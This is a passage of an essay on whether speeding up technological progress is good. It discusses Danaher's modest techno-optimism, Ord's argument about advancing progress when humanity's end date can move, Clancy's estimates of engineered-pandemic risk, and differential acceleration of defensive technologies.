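The premises are weakest when they concern the future. Danaher considers this the most significant criticism of techno-optimism and calls it, in a sense, "unassailable". Climate modelers, for example, have often assumed that technology will improve smoothly, although past improvements came in bursts, some of them due to luck. Nobody in 1928 could have forecast the discovery about ozone, and we are no better able to predict what people will learn in 2070 about what we make now.

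One of his three answers is that we don't need to predict marvellous inventions if things are already good and we only have to keep them that way. But we may not know how good things are now, just as people with CFCs in their refrigerators didn't. Another is that pessimists can't predict the future either, which is fair, but it leaves both sides without a forecast.

His third answer is that optimism can help bring about what it hopes for. He cites studies in which people with HIV or breast cancer tended to do better if they believed they could influence the outcome. Such people worry less and look after themselves more. He thinks humanity could benefit in the same way, by believing that it can choose good goals and then working for them. Extending the idea from a patient to eight billion people who want different things is a large step. Danaher accepts that strong techno-optimism is indefensible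 and defends only this modest kind, on which things may go well if people choose well. That belief is reasonable, but because it depends on people choosing well, it can't show that choosing is unnecessary.

### What if the end comes sooner?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord raised a problem in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that would remain even if every trend in the table continued. He imagines that everything that shapes the quality of life, including science, wealth, institutions and morals, is a year further along than it would have been. Economists usually reason that this would make people better off in every later year, because each improvement would arrive a year sooner. Ord points out that this overlooks what happens when humanity ends.

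Suppose humanity has four years left, and quality of life in those years will be, in invented figures, 10, 11, 12 and 13. Moving progress forward by a year could have either of two results.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress at its usual pace | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 46 |
| A year ahead, and the end date stays the same | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 50 |
| A year ahead, and the end comes a year sooner | 11 | 12 | 13 | none | 36 |

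If the end date is fixed, people miss a year worth 10 and gain one worth 14. If the end date also comes a year earlier, they miss the year worth 10 and gain nothing. Ord compares this second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

Humanity's end date would be fixed if, say, the sun burned out or an asteroid hit the earth. It would move if human progress caused it, for instance through a weapon deadlier than a nuclear bomb and easier to make. Ord finds both plausible and does not say which is more likely. He notes that, judging by the fossil record, the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century, so technology has little natural danger to protect us from, while we seem to be creating larger dangers ourselves.

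We can't tell from the history of rising life expectancy which case we are in. Someone living in the third year would see the same improvement, from 11 to 12 to 13, whether the end was fixed or about to arrive early.

Ord says he is not arguing that progress is bad. He compares the usual course with the same course moved a year earlier, so his argument does not directly count against the view that progress is better than standing still. Four years stuck at 10 would total 40, which is less than 46, though standing still could come out ahead if it also delayed the end. His argument also concerns all kinds of progress advancing together, which no single invention could bring about.

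In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord explains that the argument assumes we can add up value over time and that a good year counts equally whenever it comes. Many economists give less weight to later years. Someone who does so could still want to hurry, but Ord thinks their reason would be mere impatience, at the expense of the people who live last.

### Replies to Ord

One reply is that we need only a rough idea of how likely the different endings for humanity are. In the example, hurrying gains 4 if the end is fixed and loses 10 if it moves. The expected gain and loss balance when the chance of a fixed end is 10 divided by 14, or about 71%. In general, for hurrying to be worthwhile, the chance has to be at least the quality of life now divided by its quality in the extra year at the end. So if life at the end would be ten times as good as it is today, a 10% chance of a fixed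 end is enough. Ord gives the 10% figure in a footnote and calls this a promising way to defend progress.

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* argues that hurrying progress would bring large gains if civilisation's end is fixed by something outside its control. (Longtermists give great weight to people in the far future.) On this view, a civilisation that lasts until such an end has had time to spread and grow wise, whereas one that destroys itself was probably confined to one planet, poorly governed and short-lived. If the two endings are equally likely, it makes sense to act as though the end is fixed, because there is more to gain. But the essay also accepts that self-destruction might be 15 times as likely as a fixed end. Life in the extra year would then have to be at least 16 times as good as it is now to justify hurrying. Nobody knows either number, so the reply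 identifies what we need to estimate but doesn't settle whether hurrying is justified.

Others argue that advancing faster could make us safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, later with the economist Philip Trammell, developed a model in which richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth may raise the danger in any one year but reduce the number of dangerous years. Clancy offers some supporting evidence. The American institute that studies infectious diseases received large funding increases after AIDS appeared and again when people feared bioterrorism, and about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 concerned Covid. But people respond this way to dangers they have survived or seen coming. Ord says he would be delighted if an argument of this kind worked, but that it would be a new argument, about how long humanity lasts and not how well people live.

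Someone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals makes the present bad on balance can use the album comparison to argue for faster progress instead. If the current track is dreadful, skipping it is good, even if the album ends sooner. This argument assumes that progress will end factory farming, which it has so far expanded.

### Putting figures on the danger

Clancy attempted the kind of estimate that Ord asks for, though only for one danger. He told the podcast of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had once thought it obvious that faster science was good, but later decided it was a mistake to take this for granted. He worries that advances in biology will let small groups engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. He calls the period after this becomes possible the "time of perils".

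He compares the world as it is with one where all science stops for a year. The pause makes people in the future slightly poorer and less healthy than they would have been, and it delays the time of perils by a year. These are his main inputs:

| Input | Clancy's figure |
|---|---|
| Income gained from one year of science | 0.25% in every later year |
| Time before the average person benefits | 74 years |
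| Start of the time of perils | about 2038 |
| Extra risk of death per year, according to superforecasters | 0.0021% |
| Extra risk of death per year, according to biosecurity experts | 0.0385% |
| Chance per year that the world changes too much for past trends to be a guide | 2% |

The risk estimates come from a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, debated the questions before giving their final answers. The superforecasters' figure is equivalent to one extra pandemic as deadly as Covid was in 2021 every 48 years, and the experts' figure to one about every two and a half years.

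Clancy uses a simple story to show how much extra risk would cancel out the benefits of technological advance. A mother can delay the time of perils by one year. If she doesn't, her child will live through one more dangerous year, and if the child dies, her grandchild will never be born, so she risks two lifetimes. But her grandchild will gain the equivalent of about 0.125% of a lifetime from higher income and 0.261% from better health, or 0.386% in total. The expected loss equals this gain when the extra risk of death is half that, about 0.2% a year.

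Clancy's two full models put the turning point at 0.13% and 0.15%. The higher figure is equivalent to an attack that kills 1% of humanity every six and a half years. Both groups of forecasters expect much less than that, so on these assumptions science is well worth having. A dollar spent on it does between 48 and 326 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year, depending on the forecast and model. The result also depends on Clancy's value judgement that a year of healthy life is worth as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year.

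Once Clancy includes the risk that a virus ends civilisation, whether a pause in science is better depends on how much the rest of the future is worth, which he measures in years of the present world's well-being. Superforecasters put the risk at about 1 in 625,000 a year during the time of perils, and experts at about 1 in 4,375. A pause is better only if the future is worth more than about 19,000 to 91,000 such years on the superforecasters' estimate, or about 95 to 472 on the experts'. So a person who expects the future to be worth 5,000 such years should welcome faster science if the superforecasters are right and oppose it if the experts are.

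Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, who have the better record. But that record covers short-term questions, and nobody has a record of forecasting over a century. Another reason for caution is that there were only 14 biosecurity experts. The two groups are both well informed and differ by a factor of about 140, so Clancy's estimate can't establish whether faster science is good overall. It is useful for showing what the disagreement is about. People who argue over whether science has been good for us in the past are mostly arguing about something that hardly affects the result.

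He also leaves out the dangers of AI, partly because companies drive AI progress, while his study concerns the academic research that philanthropists and governments usually fund.

### Speeding up some kinds of technology and not others

If a few lines of research create most of the danger, it seems odd to speed up or slow down everything together. Ord calls the alternative differential progress, advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. It broadens an idea about technology that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. A government could pay for vaccines, quick tests and cleaner indoor air before new ways to alter viruses. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* would add better forecasting methods to that list.

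Ord warns supporters of progress that if advancing everything would be bad, and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts must be even worse than advancing everything. The parts most worth advancing might be moral and institutional, and it might be right to delay some science and technology.

The main objection is that nobody can sort technologies in advance. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in a 1955 essay, quoted by Clancy, that useful and harmful techniques are so entangled that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He said that governments had tried to keep military science apart from the rest, and had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. He concluded that preventing harmful technologies would require stopping all technological progress, which nobody could do. *A longtermist case* concedes much of this, although it favours sorting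 technologies where possible. Early nuclear physicists might have guessed that their work would lead to large explosives, but they learned only later that it would produce bombs able to destroy a city.

Von Neumann is most convincing about basic discoveries such as Haber's reaction, which nobody could have classed as simply good or bad. But a country could still decide whether to build a fertiliser plant or a munitions works, and good and bad uses become easier to separate as research gets closer to application. In 2011 two laboratories altered a bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. The researchers said the work would help people to recognise dangerous strains, which may be true, but a bird flu that spreads between mammals is clearly more dangerous than a better test for bird flu. The American government was able to draw a line in this kind of research, though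 scientists still dispute where it drew it. It stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014, and in 2017 it began to allow them again after reviewing each one.

Sorting also doesn't have to be perfect or permanent. Clancy observes that even several years could be quite valuable if the world is about to change a great deal, as it would if very powerful AI arrived soon. Five years is long enough to develop a vaccine. Some of the research that a defence-first funder supports will help attackers, but she only needs to do better than she would by funding research without regard to the danger.

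A bigger worry is who decides which technologies are defensive and which are dangerous. A company may call its own product defensive, and a ministry may call its rival's research dangerous. Danaher's point about institutions applies here, because selective acceleration needs regulators and funders who can say no to people with money at stake. A country without them may choose worse than it would at random.

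### Treating a good average as a verdict on the next case

Science has added many years to people's lives, and some people cite that record to defend making a flu virus more contagious in a laboratory. But the record supports only a presumption in favour of the next discovery, and we already have a reason to worry about this one, because a more contagious virus could infect more people.

Suppose that 999 of 1,000 inventions each save 1,000 lives and the last one kills 500,000 people. The net average is about 500 lives saved per invention, so a funder who had to support all or none of them would be right to support them all. But if she can see that one of them is a new nerve gas, the average gives her no reason to fund it.

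Another weakness of averaging past cases is that the average can't include a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to calculate it. So although the figures for child mortality are good evidence that ordinary inventions usually help people, they are much poorer evidence about an invention that could kill everybody.

People who make this mistake tend to give the same answer whatever the invention is. One way to check for it is to ask them what the new invention has in common with those that turned out well. A faulty pressure cooker does harm in one kitchen, and the maker can recall the rest. A contagious virus can't be recalled, and it spreads to people who never agreed to the experiment. Someone who can explain why the new invention resembles the pressure cooker has an argument for expecting it to turn out well too.

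Pessimists can misuse an overall judgment of technology in the same way. Someone who reads Ord and concludes that we should slow down may start objecting to every new device, including the surgeon's painless stitch. But the stitch doesn't bring human extinction any closer, and delaying it would only cause patients more pain.
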